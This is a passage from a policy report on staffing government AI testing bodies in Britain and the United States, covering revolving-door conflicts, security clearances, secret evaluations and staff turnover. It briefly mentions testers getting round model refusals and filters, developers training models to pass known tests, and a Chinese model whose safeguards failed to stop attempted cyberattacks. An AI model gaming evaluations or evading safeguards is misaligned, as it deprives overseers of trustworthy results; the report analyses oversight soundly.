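Most of the employers that hire people leaving the SEC and the patent office are law firms that represent companies. A tough SEC lawyer does no direct harm to the law firm that later hires her, and may even bring it more clients. An AI tester who recommends delaying a release, however, could cost her future employer a great deal of money. Credit-rating analysts who later join companies they have rated are a closer comparison. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research that found these analysts gave their future employers modestly higher ratings. Another study found about the same favouritism among analysts who were more accurate overall.

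AI developers also have a strong reason to hire people who find faults, since they need their own staff to attack safeguards and test for dangerous abilities. A government tester who breaks a company's newest safeguard shows that they have these skills, so the hope of a job at a developer probably encourages testers to look hard for technical flaws. It is more likely to distort their judgment of whether a flaw is serious enough to delay a release or to make public.

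Because there are only a few frontier developers, a tester knows which companies might hire her. She may deal with all of them, and many of their engineers will know her reputation. In the patent study, examiners were lenient even toward firms they had only some chance of joining. If AI testers behave the same way, they could be lenient toward every developer, and comparing their treatment of different companies would not reveal the bias.

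It would be almost impossible to measure such a bias with statistics. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference Miller and Curry found, 30 per cent against 37 per cent, a study would need about 700 independent decisions in each group, or 1,400 in total. A body that made 50 important decisions a year would take 28 years to make that many. Governments will have to choose their rules by analogy with other fields and have a second person review individual decisions.

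The evidence on people who come from industry is somewhat reassuring. In a smaller set of SEC lawyers with experience in private law firms, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in case outcomes. But some former employees of AI companies still own a large stake in the company they left, whereas law firms did not usually owe shares to lawyers who had moved to the SEC.

### Matt Clifford and ARIA

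A conflict of this kind became public in Britain in September 2026 at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky scientific research with public money but does not supervise AI companies. Matt Clifford had chaired ARIA since 2022 and had also written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan.

The science minister, McDonald (2026), told a Commons committee by letter that officials learned on 31 July that Clifford planned to join Anthropic, and in August agreed terms that would let him keep his ARIA post. He was to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and not use ARIA's information to help it. Anthropic announced his appointment on 2 September. According to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), his job was to manage the company's dealings with governments outside North America.

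Two days later Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, wrote to the government. In the letter, published by UK Parliament, she asked whether ministers would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. He said he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work, but Stan notes that the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out.

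The early safeguards worked in that officials knew about the conflict a month before the public did and agreed terms to manage it. But officials had concentrated on whether Clifford could stay out of particular decisions, while many MPs were worried about how the arrangement looked. The Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) asks how much thought the department had given to appearances and whether it would publish its assessment, but does not allege that he had favoured Anthropic. If officials had published it in August, the objections would have come before he started the new job.

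The arrangements for Clifford's last weeks were stricter. He was to stay until 6 November, and ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Because of its chair's new job, the agency also could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time.

An AI tester could do very little of her job under similar terms. Clifford had to withdraw from any discussion that could affect the wider AI sector in a way that disproportionately benefited Anthropic. A harsh finding about an OpenAI model could have that effect, because the two companies compete for the same customers.

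### What the remedies cost

Recusal is the least disruptive remedy for a large team. US law already requires officials to withdraw from matters that affect a company while they negotiate a job with it, as Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* explains. If there are five developers, an official negotiating with one can still work on the other four, at least under a narrow definition of a conflict, but an official negotiating with three can work on only two. UK AISI can probably find someone else to take over, but CAISI's teams are so small that losing one or two people from an urgent test could delay it.

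Divestment, or selling shares that create a conflict, removes the financial stake but can be expensive for the recruit. The American government can reduce the cost by letting officials who have to sell defer capital gains tax if they reinvest the money in approved assets such as diversified funds. That does not help with unvested shares, which the owner cannot sell. A company could let the recruit's unvested shares keep vesting while she is on leave, but then she would be testing models with several hundred thousand dollars a year depending on the company's success.

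American cooling-off rules mainly restrict lobbying and leave former officials free to take most jobs. An official who worked substantially on a specific matter can never represent anyone else before the government on that matter, according to the US ethics office's guide *Post-Employment*. The ban lasts two years if the matter was under her official responsibility in her last year but she did not work on it substantially. A CAISI tester could generally move to Anthropic the next day and help to train its models, as long as she did not represent the company before the government.

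Senior officials also have to wait a year before lobbying their former department. In 2026 this rule applies to people with base pay of about $197,220 or more, 86.5 per cent of the $228,000 ceiling for senior executives. The pay cap of $197,200 keeps ordinary specialists below that level, but many of the 15 experts whom H.R. 9363 would exempt from normal pay rules could be above it. The wait would matter little to an engineer returning to research, but it might deter someone who hoped to run a developer's government relations.

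British rules can require former officials to wait before taking a new job or to accept conditions on it, but the rules rely heavily on the officials' honesty. A 2025 *Advice letter* to Liam Booth-Smith, a former Downing Street chief of staff who was joining Anthropic, reminded him that he was personally responsible for managing the propriety of the appointment.

Economists disagree about how many recruits such limits put off. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that Lucca and his co-authors warned that restrictions could make it harder to attract and keep the best people. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) used payroll records for 22 million federal employees and found that salaries bunch just below the level that triggers the one-year lobbying ban, which suggests that some officials avoid a pay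 rise to protect their future prospects. The bunching was concentrated in agencies with broad regulatory powers.

Yet the same researchers estimate that tighter restrictions would reduce the supply of workers to the public sector by only 0.14 per cent, according to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*. Removing all restrictions would increase supply by 0.07 per cent and make regulators almost 3 per cent more lenient. These estimates favour cooling-off periods, but they cover the public workforce as a whole, and most federal employees do not have an AI company offering them $500,000 a year. The effect on AI engineers could easily be many times larger, especially if a government banned them from taking such jobs altogether.

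If UK AISI made its staff wait a year without pay before joining a developer, a senior specialist would lose about $475,000, based on Anthropic's average cost per employee excluding equity. This would raise the total cost of a two-year stay from $500,000 to $975,000 and undo most of the advantage of offering short appointments.

American banking law has a narrower restriction on moves to industry. A senior examiner who has had lead responsibility for a bank must wait a year before working for that bank, but can join a different one immediately. A supervisor of AI developers could similarly assign each senior tester to one developer and ban her only from joining that company, but she would then learn less about the other developers and find it harder to compare them.

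A government could also pay former staff while they wait to join a developer. If 50 of UK AISI's 100 technical staff left each year and a third of them joined developers, a year's pay for those 17 people at the top rate would cost about £2.8 million, or 4 per cent of the institute's budget. They could spend the year on published research that gave them no access to companies' secrets. Each would still earn about $250,000 less that year than at Anthropic, so some engineers would not apply to the institute.

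## What security clearances open and whom they exclude

Some tests of AI models involve classified information, which an engineer can see only with a security clearance. Governments grant clearances only after checking a person's background, so an engineer who joins for two years may spend the first few months unable to do part of the job. Private auditors usually lack clearances, so a cleared public team may notice dangers that better-paid outsiders would miss.

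### British and American clearances

Every British civil servant must pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, a check of identity, right to work, employment history and unspent criminal convictions. The government's guidance, *National security vetting*, does not count this as a clearance. The counter-terrorist check (CTC) adds spent convictions and the records of MI5, the domestic security service. The security check (SC) adds credit history. Developed vetting (DV) adds interviews with the applicant and referees, and a full review of the applicant's finances. The applicant's interview usually lasts about three hours and covers family, drug use, political views and foreign travel, according to *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the vetting agency's guide for applicants.

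The main American clearance levels are Secret and Top Secret. Applicants fill in a long form about where they have lived and worked, their foreign contacts, their debts and any drug use. For Top Secret, investigators also interview people who know them. Agencies divide the most sensitive intelligence into compartments, and even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs separate permission for each. A different law covers nuclear weapon designs, and the Energy Department grants the clearances for them, so an engineer cleared to read intercepted messages at the NSA cannot automatically see those designs.

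The residence figures below come from AISI. The British times are the vetting agency's targets, taken from the *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* by the NAO, the public spending watchdog. The American times are averages for defence contractors' staff in mid-2026, reported by ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances.

| Clearance | What it opens | Residence or citizenship | Time |
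|---|---|---|---|
| UK counter-terrorist check | Material useful to terrorists; some guarded sites | Usually 2+ years in the UK | Target: 85% within 25 days |
| UK security check | Regular access to SECRET; occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | Usually 2+ years in the UK | Target: 85% within 25 days |
| UK developed vetting | Regular access to TOP SECRET; any TOP SECRET codeword material | Usually 10+ years in the UK | Target: 85% within 95 days |
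| US Secret | Secret material | Citizenship, with narrow exceptions | Average: 197 days |
| US Top Secret | Top Secret material | Citizenship, with narrow exceptions | Average: 243 days |
| US compartmented access | Particular intelligence programmes | Citizenship, with narrow exceptions | Extra approval after the background investigation |

Britain looks much faster, but its targets cover only the vetting agency's part of the work. In ONR's *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulator said it aimed to finish its own part within a further 95 days, so the whole process could take six months. The agency has also missed its targets at times. The NAO found that it completed only 7 per cent of DV cases within 95 days in April 2022. Parallel Parliament's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025) records that Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament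 the agency was meeting all its targets again. When asked about the longest waits, he declined on security grounds to give detailed figures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026), so outsiders cannot check his account. The Home Office's *How long will it take to process my security clearance application?* tells applicants that 75 per cent of clearances are processed within 38 days.

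The average wait for a US Top Secret clearance is 243 days, a third of a two-year appointment. New employees could do unclassified work in the meantime, and some people get interim clearances. But developers offer access to a model for up to 30 days before wider release, too little time to clear a specialist to examine it. Governments therefore have to clear specialists before they know which ones they will need.

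Britain's vetting agency advises applicants whose post requires clearance not to leave their current job until the clearance comes through. An engineer moving from a frontier developer might therefore keep working there for several more months after accepting a job examining its models.

### What a cleared examiner can do

A clearance gives an examiner a better idea of who might misuse a model. Suppose a new model can find flaws in the control software of water plants. A tester without a clearance can discover this, but a cleared tester may also know that a hostile group has been trying to attack such plants and has failed because it lacks this skill, which would make the test result much more urgent.

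She may also be able to test models on real networks. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that current and former officials told the New York Times the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks, and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A private auditor has to build a simulated network, which may not resemble a real one.

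Britain's testing institute, UK AISI, has close ties to the country's intelligence agencies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through the institute. In autumn 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, became its interim director, a move likely to strengthen such partnerships, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In the United States, CAISI has overseen a group called TRAINS, which brings several agencies together to test models for national security risks, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

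### Marking answers that are themselves secret

The strongest argument for clearances is that some tests have secret answers. For example, an examiner may want to know whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon. Much of the physics is public, but important details are secret, and published accounts contain gaps and mistakes.

Suppose an evaluator asks 40 questions and marks the replies against the best public sources, which are wrong on eight of them. A model that repeats those sources would score 40, while a model that has worked out the correct answers would score 32. The more dangerous model would rank lower, and she could not tell this from the results.

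An examiner with access to weapons scientists can avoid this, but the test becomes much harder to run. The scientists write the questions and the answer key. The questions may reveal which problems matter most, and a correct reply would be secret, so the developer has to install a copy of the model on a classified computer system. Machine-learning engineers then use several attempts and suitable tools to get the best answers the model can give, and the scientists mark them. They also need to know how far a competent physicist could get with a library, since a model that only makes library material quicker to find adds little risk.

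Examiners need to mark a model's answers accurately because errors accumulate. If a design needs ten independent answers to be right, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time gets all ten right in about 11 per cent of attempts (0.8¹⁰). A model that is right 95 per cent of the time does so in about 60 per cent. In a real design the answers are not independent, and even a correct design is useless without the nuclear material. But an examiner who cannot tell 80 per cent accuracy from 95 per cent could badly misjudge the danger.

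The cleared team then has trouble reporting what it found. It can tell the developer that the model gives out too much sensitive information, but saying which answers were right would confirm the secrets. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, partly solved this problem in 2025. The agency wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with the company's engineers, who used it to build a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons.

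Clearances help less with marking models' answers in other fields. Much of the relevant biology is in scientific journals. In hacking, an attack either works or fails, so the tester needs no secret answer key, though intelligence can still help her choose realistic targets. In chemistry, a public test may be good enough for some purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale, a private company, worked with CAISSI to publish a test called DualChem, which is meant to help agencies judge the risk from models' chemical knowledge. Cleared chemists could check whether DualChem ranks models in the same order as a secret test. If it did, uncleared staff could do most of the testing.

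### The engineers whom governments cannot clear

A clearance adds nothing to a person's knowledge of machine learning. A weapons scientist who knows every correct answer may still accept a model's first refusal as proof that it is safe, while an engineer who could get past the refusal may not recognise a dangerous reply. Very few people can do both, so governments have to put weapons scientists and engineers in the same team.

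Most of the engineers in such a team may not need high clearances. They can build the testing software and try it on harmless questions, then hand it to a few cleared colleagues. AISI's September 2026 advert for people to attack models' safeguards fits this arrangement. AISI requires only the baseline check, strongly prefers people eligible for a CTC, and will state any need for higher clearance "by exception". But when something goes wrong in the secret test, the cleared staff can't show the transcript to the person who built the software.

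Residence rules make it hard to find enough people for the cleared half of the team. An Indian engineer who moves to London and joins UK AISI in December 2026 could normally get SC clearance from about the end of 2028 and DV clearance from about the end of 2036. If she stays for only two years, she will probably never see Top Secret material.

The same rules can exclude British citizens whom the institute would most like to hire, such as someone returning from five years at a developer in San Francisco. Even the baseline check requires extra documents from people who have spent six months or more abroad in the last three years, according to Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2025). The residence periods are meant to ensure that investigators can find enough records, so they are not absolute. The Welsh parliament's *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020)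 says that a lack of UK residence does not necessarily rule out clearance, provided the checks produce usable results. An applicant who has lived in a friendly country may have a better chance than one who has lived in China.

A small specialised team may have nobody who meets the residency requirement for Developed Vetting (DV). If 30 per cent of UK AISI's engineers had lived in Britain long enough, a randomly chosen group of five would contain nobody eligible about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). The institute does not publish the real proportion.

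CAISI excludes foreigners before clearances become an issue, because it can hire only citizens. US rules let agencies give a foreigner with special expertise limited access to classified information, but only if investigators can examine the last ten years of the person's life and the government would share the information with that person's country. These conditions might allow a British researcher to work on some projects, but they almost certainly exclude Chinese researchers, even though China has trained a large share of the world's AI researchers.

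The AI Office depends on member states for both clearances and intelligence, because the EU has no spy agency of its own. The office's examiners could have strong legal powers over a developer and still know less than a national government about who wants to misuse the developer's model.

### Clearances outside government

The United States and Britain both clear contractors as well as public employees. ClearanceJobs reports that about 984,000 people in American industry were enrolled in the government's continuous vetting programme in mid-2026, roughly a quarter of everyone in it. Frontier developers that sell to intelligence and defence agencies need cleared staff, so some people at a company may be able to see the same material as its examiners.

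A private auditor can get clearances only through a sponsor with a reason to give it access, and in Britain the sponsoring authority, not the individual, owns the clearance. If the NSA hired METR to run a secret test, METR's engineers could get clearances and might do the work better than the agency's staff. But the agency would then decide what they saw and what they could publish, so METR would lose some of the independence that makes its reports useful. The lasting advantage of governments is that they control the secrets and can choose when to share them with outsiders.

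### The June 2026 order

In May 2026 spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The order President Trump signed on 2 June gave national security agencies the lead, at least for hacking. It requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. They must consult the head of NIST on the process, but the White House did not include the head of NIST among the officials it named to advise the NSA's director on which models cross the threshold.

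The government's stated reason is that advanced models raise new security problems that require agencies to act together. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order does not explain why the measurements must be secret, but there are sensible reasons: criminals could use detailed results to choose a model, and developers cannot train a model to pass a test they have never seen. Private auditors can also prevent such training, simply by keeping their test questions confidential.

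The secrecy extends beyond the measurements to the framework for developers' voluntary cooperation. The order did not classify the framework, but the White House planned to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). When the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the records, it received 132 pages with almost everything blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

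Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objected that a developer can neither see nor contest the test that decides whether its model is covered (Breaking Defense, 2026). This is less serious than it would be under a licensing system, because the label alone doesn't oblige the developer to do anything. Still, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that most developers' employees have no clearance. The engineers best placed to notice a bad test may therefore never learn how it works.

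The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to all the models and would take advantage of it, according to Defense One. An agency that wants to use a model's hacking skills may be well qualified to judge them, but it has less reason than a civilian tester to want them restricted.

### The halt to publication

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, and that it came amid concern about models helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models for the government. A White House spokeswoman said only that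 many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

Some publications have appeared despite the halt. In July, NIST's website carried CAISI and UK AISI's joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and DualChem followed in October. It is unclear whether officials have relaxed the instruction or are approving publications one at a time.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let CAISI keep testing and to publish its research "to the extent possible". In a letter dated 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, objected in a letter released in August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) that CAISI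 no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to study them and publish as appropriate. He also asked the Commerce Secretary to justify blocking the reports.

The case for publishing CAISI's results is strong for models that anyone can download. China's government can test DeepSeek's models for itself, so hiding the results keeps little from it, while an American hospital deciding whether to use one loses useful advice. The case for secrecy is stronger when a report would describe a new way to attack a model that millions of people already use, but CAISI could leave out the method and publish the rest.

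Secrecy also makes mistakes in the tests harder to find, because outsiders cannot read the questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, is public, so the research organisation FutureHouse was able to check chemistry and biology questions from it in 2025. FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the official answer to about 29 per cent of them. The test's makers did their own review and put the figure nearer 18 per cent.

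The Federation of American Scientists wants cleared research centres such as MITRE to check the NSA's tests of AI models. In *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, it warns that the NSA could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through without safeguards. Companies may also decide not to take part if they cannot tell whether the agency treats them all alike. Under the proposal, a research centre would test each model on secure computers and report whether it is above the threshold, below it or undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the decision.

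The proposal estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. Even $20 million a year is twice what Congress appropriated for CAISI in 2026. The centres would be independent of the developers, but much less independent of the NSA, which belongs to the same department that would fund them and assign their work. They could catch a faulty answer key or a badly run test. A centre that thought the threshold itself was wrong would have to tell its own sponsor, in a classified report that the public could not read.

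## How permanent public staff are in practice

Long experience of the same companies, like security clearances, could make up for weaker technical skills in a public team. Suppose a developer says that a new filter has fixed a fault in its model's safeguards. A new examiner can test the filter, but one who has followed the company since 2024 may remember that its engineers said the same about an earlier filter, which testers got round within a week, and so test this one harder.

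A long-serving public examiner can also compare companies. Every developer has some reason to present its own practices as normal, but an examiner who has seen inside four of them knows which one monitors its AI agents least closely. Private auditors see several developers too, but confidentiality terms can stop them from using what they learned at one company to question another. A public examiner's pay also doesn't depend on pleasing a developer. Long service helps with other parts of government as well, because intelligence officers tend to share more with people they have worked with before.

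UK AISI and CAISI don't need developers' money, but where testing is voluntary this makes them only partly independent. They still need developers to keep sending them models, so both have some reason to avoid a quarrel. The other advantages of public staff depend on people staying, or at least leaving good records behind. Records can preserve test results, code and letters, but they are much worse at preserving why a team gave up on a test or which of a company's engineers gives straight answers.

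### How much turnover a team can stand

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI publishes a turnover rate for its technical staff. The best benchmark is a study of American banking regulators by Lucca and colleagues, which found that 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. If people left at a steady rate, those figures imply yearly losses of about 4 and 14 per cent (0.88 and 0.64 are roughly 0.96³ and 0.86³). By comparison, a team whose members stay two years on average loses about half its members each year.

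Institutional memory depends on whether anyone who worked on a case is still there when the same problem comes up again. If a share *s* of staff remain after three years, and *k* people worked on the case, the chance that at least one of them remains is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*, provided each decides independently whether to stay.

| Staff leaving each year | One person on the case | Two people | Five people | Ten people |
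|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (bank regulators who started in 1988) | 88% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 14% (those who started two decades later) | 64% | 87% | 99% | over 99% |
| 50% (two-year average stay) | 13% | 23% | 49% | 74% |

So if a supervisor assigns two people to each case, it can lose staff as fast as the later bank regulators did and still have at least one of the two left for most cases. With two-year stays, even a team of five (about the average at CAISSI if it has 30 people) has only a 50% chance of keeping any of its original members.

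These figures are probably too optimistic. Some of the bank regulators moved to another agency, taking what they remembered with them. Colleagues also tend to leave together, which violates the assumption that departures are independent. If everyone in the bottom row left after exactly two years, nobody would remain.

### Changes of leader at the American centre

The American centre had two directors and an acting director between April and July 2026. The first was Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. There are two accounts of why he left the centre.

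According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the Commerce Department picked Burns and then chose someone else while he was still onboarding. A department official thanked him for being willing to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. But the Washington Post, as relayed by MeriTalk, reported that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. At the time, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon because it had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models.

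The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because someone four days into a job is usually still completing paperwork, and the department's statement gives no reason that conflicts with the Post's. I therefore put more weight on the Post's explanation, though it rests on a single newspaper's reporting. If it is right, the case is a bad sign for recruitment, because the man seems to have lost his job over recent work at a frontier developer, which is the experience a testing centre most needs.

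His replacement, Chris Fall, lasted three months. Fall had spent much of his career in or near government, with posts at the Office of Naval Research, the Energy Department and the White House science office, followed by three years as a vice president at MITRE (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios that he was resigning. A department official said that the appointment had always been temporary, and that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks.

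A person can resign from a temporary job, but when the department announced Fall in April, its spokesman called him the "next Director" and, in the statement Mitchell quotes, did not describe the post as temporary. In his August letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026) cites a third version, public reporting that the White House had forced out both men, and asks for the justification.

Raman took over as acting director while continuing to run NIST, which he had joined as director less than three weeks earlier, on 30 June. The department expected to name a permanent head "in the coming weeks". Sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, ABC News reported that there still wasn't one.

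The planned move of three senior officials to the White House would take more experience out of the centre but keep it in government. According to Reuters, citing The Information, the three would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around when Burns left. The centre's staff may therefore have had several bosses for most of the year, even when they had a director.

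The White House officials they deal with also keep changing, and turnover on both sides makes it hard to build trust between agencies. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that David Sacks had left to join the President's council of science advisers and that his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of the month. In October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy.

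None of this shows that the centre's engineers are leaving. ABC News mentions departures without giving a number. Paul Christiano, who joined in April 2024, was still head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer. He had stayed through a change of president, a change in the centre's name and the departure of both of that year's directors. A technical team can remain intact through considerable upheaval in leadership, particularly if its members joined for the work.

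### The cuts at NIST in 2025

Most American civil servants do not get job security until they finish a probationary period, usually their first year or two. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) reports that in February 2025 the Trump administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST. Axios wrote that this would leave the AI Safety Institute, as the centre was then called, "gutted". A new body is especially exposed to such cuts because most of its staff are recent hires.

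In March, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15 per cent of the planned number, and 42 of them worked in offices that handle semiconductor subsidies. None were technical staff, according to Axios (2025). One dismissed employee claimed that two-thirds of the subsidy programme's staff had gone, according to Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025). The 2025 dismissals therefore did not empty the testing centre.

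The planned cuts could still have put people off. Frazier argued that AI experts considering government jobs might reconsider once they saw how little security those jobs offered. That seems likely, since a candidate in the spring of 2025 would have read about the planned cuts before learning how few NIST made. Someone who accepts $197,200 instead of $500,000 is giving up salary partly for stability, and should want a higher salary if that stability is doubtful.

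Far more people left NIST during the year by other routes. APS News (2026) reports that more than 700 left in total. Only about 80 of them used the government's deferred resignation programme, which paid people for several months if they agreed to leave. NIST had around 3,400 employees before the cuts, so it lost roughly 20 per cent of them, while the federal workforce as a whole shrank by 10 per cent. Zhang (2026) reports that including January 2026 doubles NASA's losses since Trump took office, from 12 to 24 per cent, but barely changes the percentages at the other science agencies.

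One in five is a higher rate than the 14 per cent I calculated for the later bank regulators, and the losses included people with the kind of institutional memory that governments are supposed to have. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports 89 lost jobs at the laboratory that tests and validates the government's encryption. HSToday's *NIST Hit by Wave of Key Cyber Departures* names three long-serving leaders who left the computer security division: its chief, Matthew Scholl, and the heads of two of its groups, Tim Hall and David Ferraiolo. About ten of their colleagues also left. The testing centre is a separate part of NIST, but its hacking specialists would naturally have asked these people for advice.

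### Departures in London

UK AISI has had less upheaval, with no mass dismissals and no director removed within days, but most of the people who built it have left or reduced their hours. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of its founders, left in August 2024 after two years in government (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024). Geoffrey Irving started as a research director in April 2024, became chief scientist and left in May 2026. Jade Leung gave up her full-time jobs as chief technology officer and adviser to the Prime Minister at the end of September 2026; the Cabinet Office cited personal circumstances.

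Irving's role makes him a good test of the argument about institutional memory. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that he began by spending about 80 per cent of his time on safety cases, the arguments developers make that a model is safe, and ended by spending 80 per cent on wider questions, divided among most of the institute's research teams. Someone in that role carries knowledge between teams, and his successor will need time to learn who is working on what.

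Irving says he left for family reasons, and he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area. But those reasons don't explain why several colleagues also left to join his next project. In June he launched Sequent Research, a non-profit that works on making very advanced AI safe. Sequent named two members of UK AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, among its founders, and said that more researchers from the team were joining. Irving renamed the non-profit Resolution two weeks later.

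The alignment team had been running the Alignment Project, a £30 million grant programme. Whoever manages those grants now may have to judge research that former colleagues chose to fund, without having them in the office to explain why.

UK AISI also competes for staff with Resolution, which is independent of the AI companies. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and mostly wants experienced researchers, whom UK AISI is also short of. Its founders admit that they may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people as everyone else. They could have joined a developer but chose not to, partly so that they could speak out if alignment turned out to be too hard. Rules restricting moves from government to the companies it examines would not have kept them at UK AISI.

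Resolution also has a lot of money. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, and pay well above what non-profits and universities normally offer. The total is nearly twice UK AISI's annual budget, though Resolution will spend it over more than a year. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation.

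Irving and Leung have kept ties to the British institute since leaving. Irving still advises it, and Leung is its vice-chair, as well as a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce and a part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors in late November. De Zoete already knew the subject, having advised Rishi Sunak on AI in 2023, when Sunak set up the institute. A new director can ask these people what happened in 2024. Burns and Fall do not seem to have a similar arrangement.

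Less senior staff leave too. Tom Reed, who worked mostly on testing models before release, went from UK AISI to the think tank GovAI and then became a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit. His general knowledge of testing is still useful to the field, but he cannot share confidential details about a developer with his audience.

A few named departures are too few to estimate a turnover rate, and the news is more likely to cover a chief scientist leaving than an engineer staying for four years. If UK AISI loses staff at the later bank regulators' rate, about 14 of its 100 technical staff leave each year, and most of them would never appear in the news. The evidence on its leaders is better and suggests that they normally stay two or three years.

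### Whether private auditors last longer

METR and Apollo do not publish comparable turnover figures either. METR grew out of a project that began in 2022 and Apollo dates from 2023, so both are nearly as young as UK AISI. The comparison can therefore only cover how each kind of organisation might fail.

An auditor that charges developers has very few possible clients. If it has five who pay equally, a harsh report that drives one away could cost it a fifth of its income. An auditor funded by donations avoids this problem but may depend heavily on one or two donors. Resolution, a research organisation rather than an auditor, has only one funder for now. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $454,000 per employee for an American government centre, a staff of 60 would use up the $108 million base in about four years, or sooner if Resolution spends heavily on computing. That is still further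 ahead than CAISSI can plan on an annual appropriation.

Its launch also allows a small direct comparison of how a government body and a non-profit cope with losing staff. Three of the seven founders came from UK AISI and the other four, including head of research Daniel Murfet, came from Timaeus, a much smaller research non-profit. UK AISI lost its chief scientist and part of one team, while Timaeus gave up much of its leadership in what amounted to a merger. The two groups kept working together, so much of their research knowledge survived, but only UK AISI could absorb the loss easily.

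A private auditor can disappear quickly. Arthur Andersen had about 85,000 staff when its client Enron collapsed in late 2001. Other clients left, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and by the end of August 2002 it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Many of its accountants moved to rival firms and took clients with them, so a company could lose its auditor and still have the same person checking its books. A government supervisor is more likely to survive while its staff change.

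### What remains when people leave

The American centre has carried on in this way. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived a change of president, although the centre renegotiated them. Soon after Burns left, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements cover tests before and after release. In July, the month Fall resigned, the centre and UK AISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

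UK AISI has also continued under three prime ministers, Sunak, Keir Starmer and Burnham. A developer that waits for an awkward official to leave will still have to deal with her successor, who inherits the agreements, the software and the test results. This continuity is an advantage over an auditor that might close, and it lets a public team compare a company's models over several years even if nobody on the team has been there that long.

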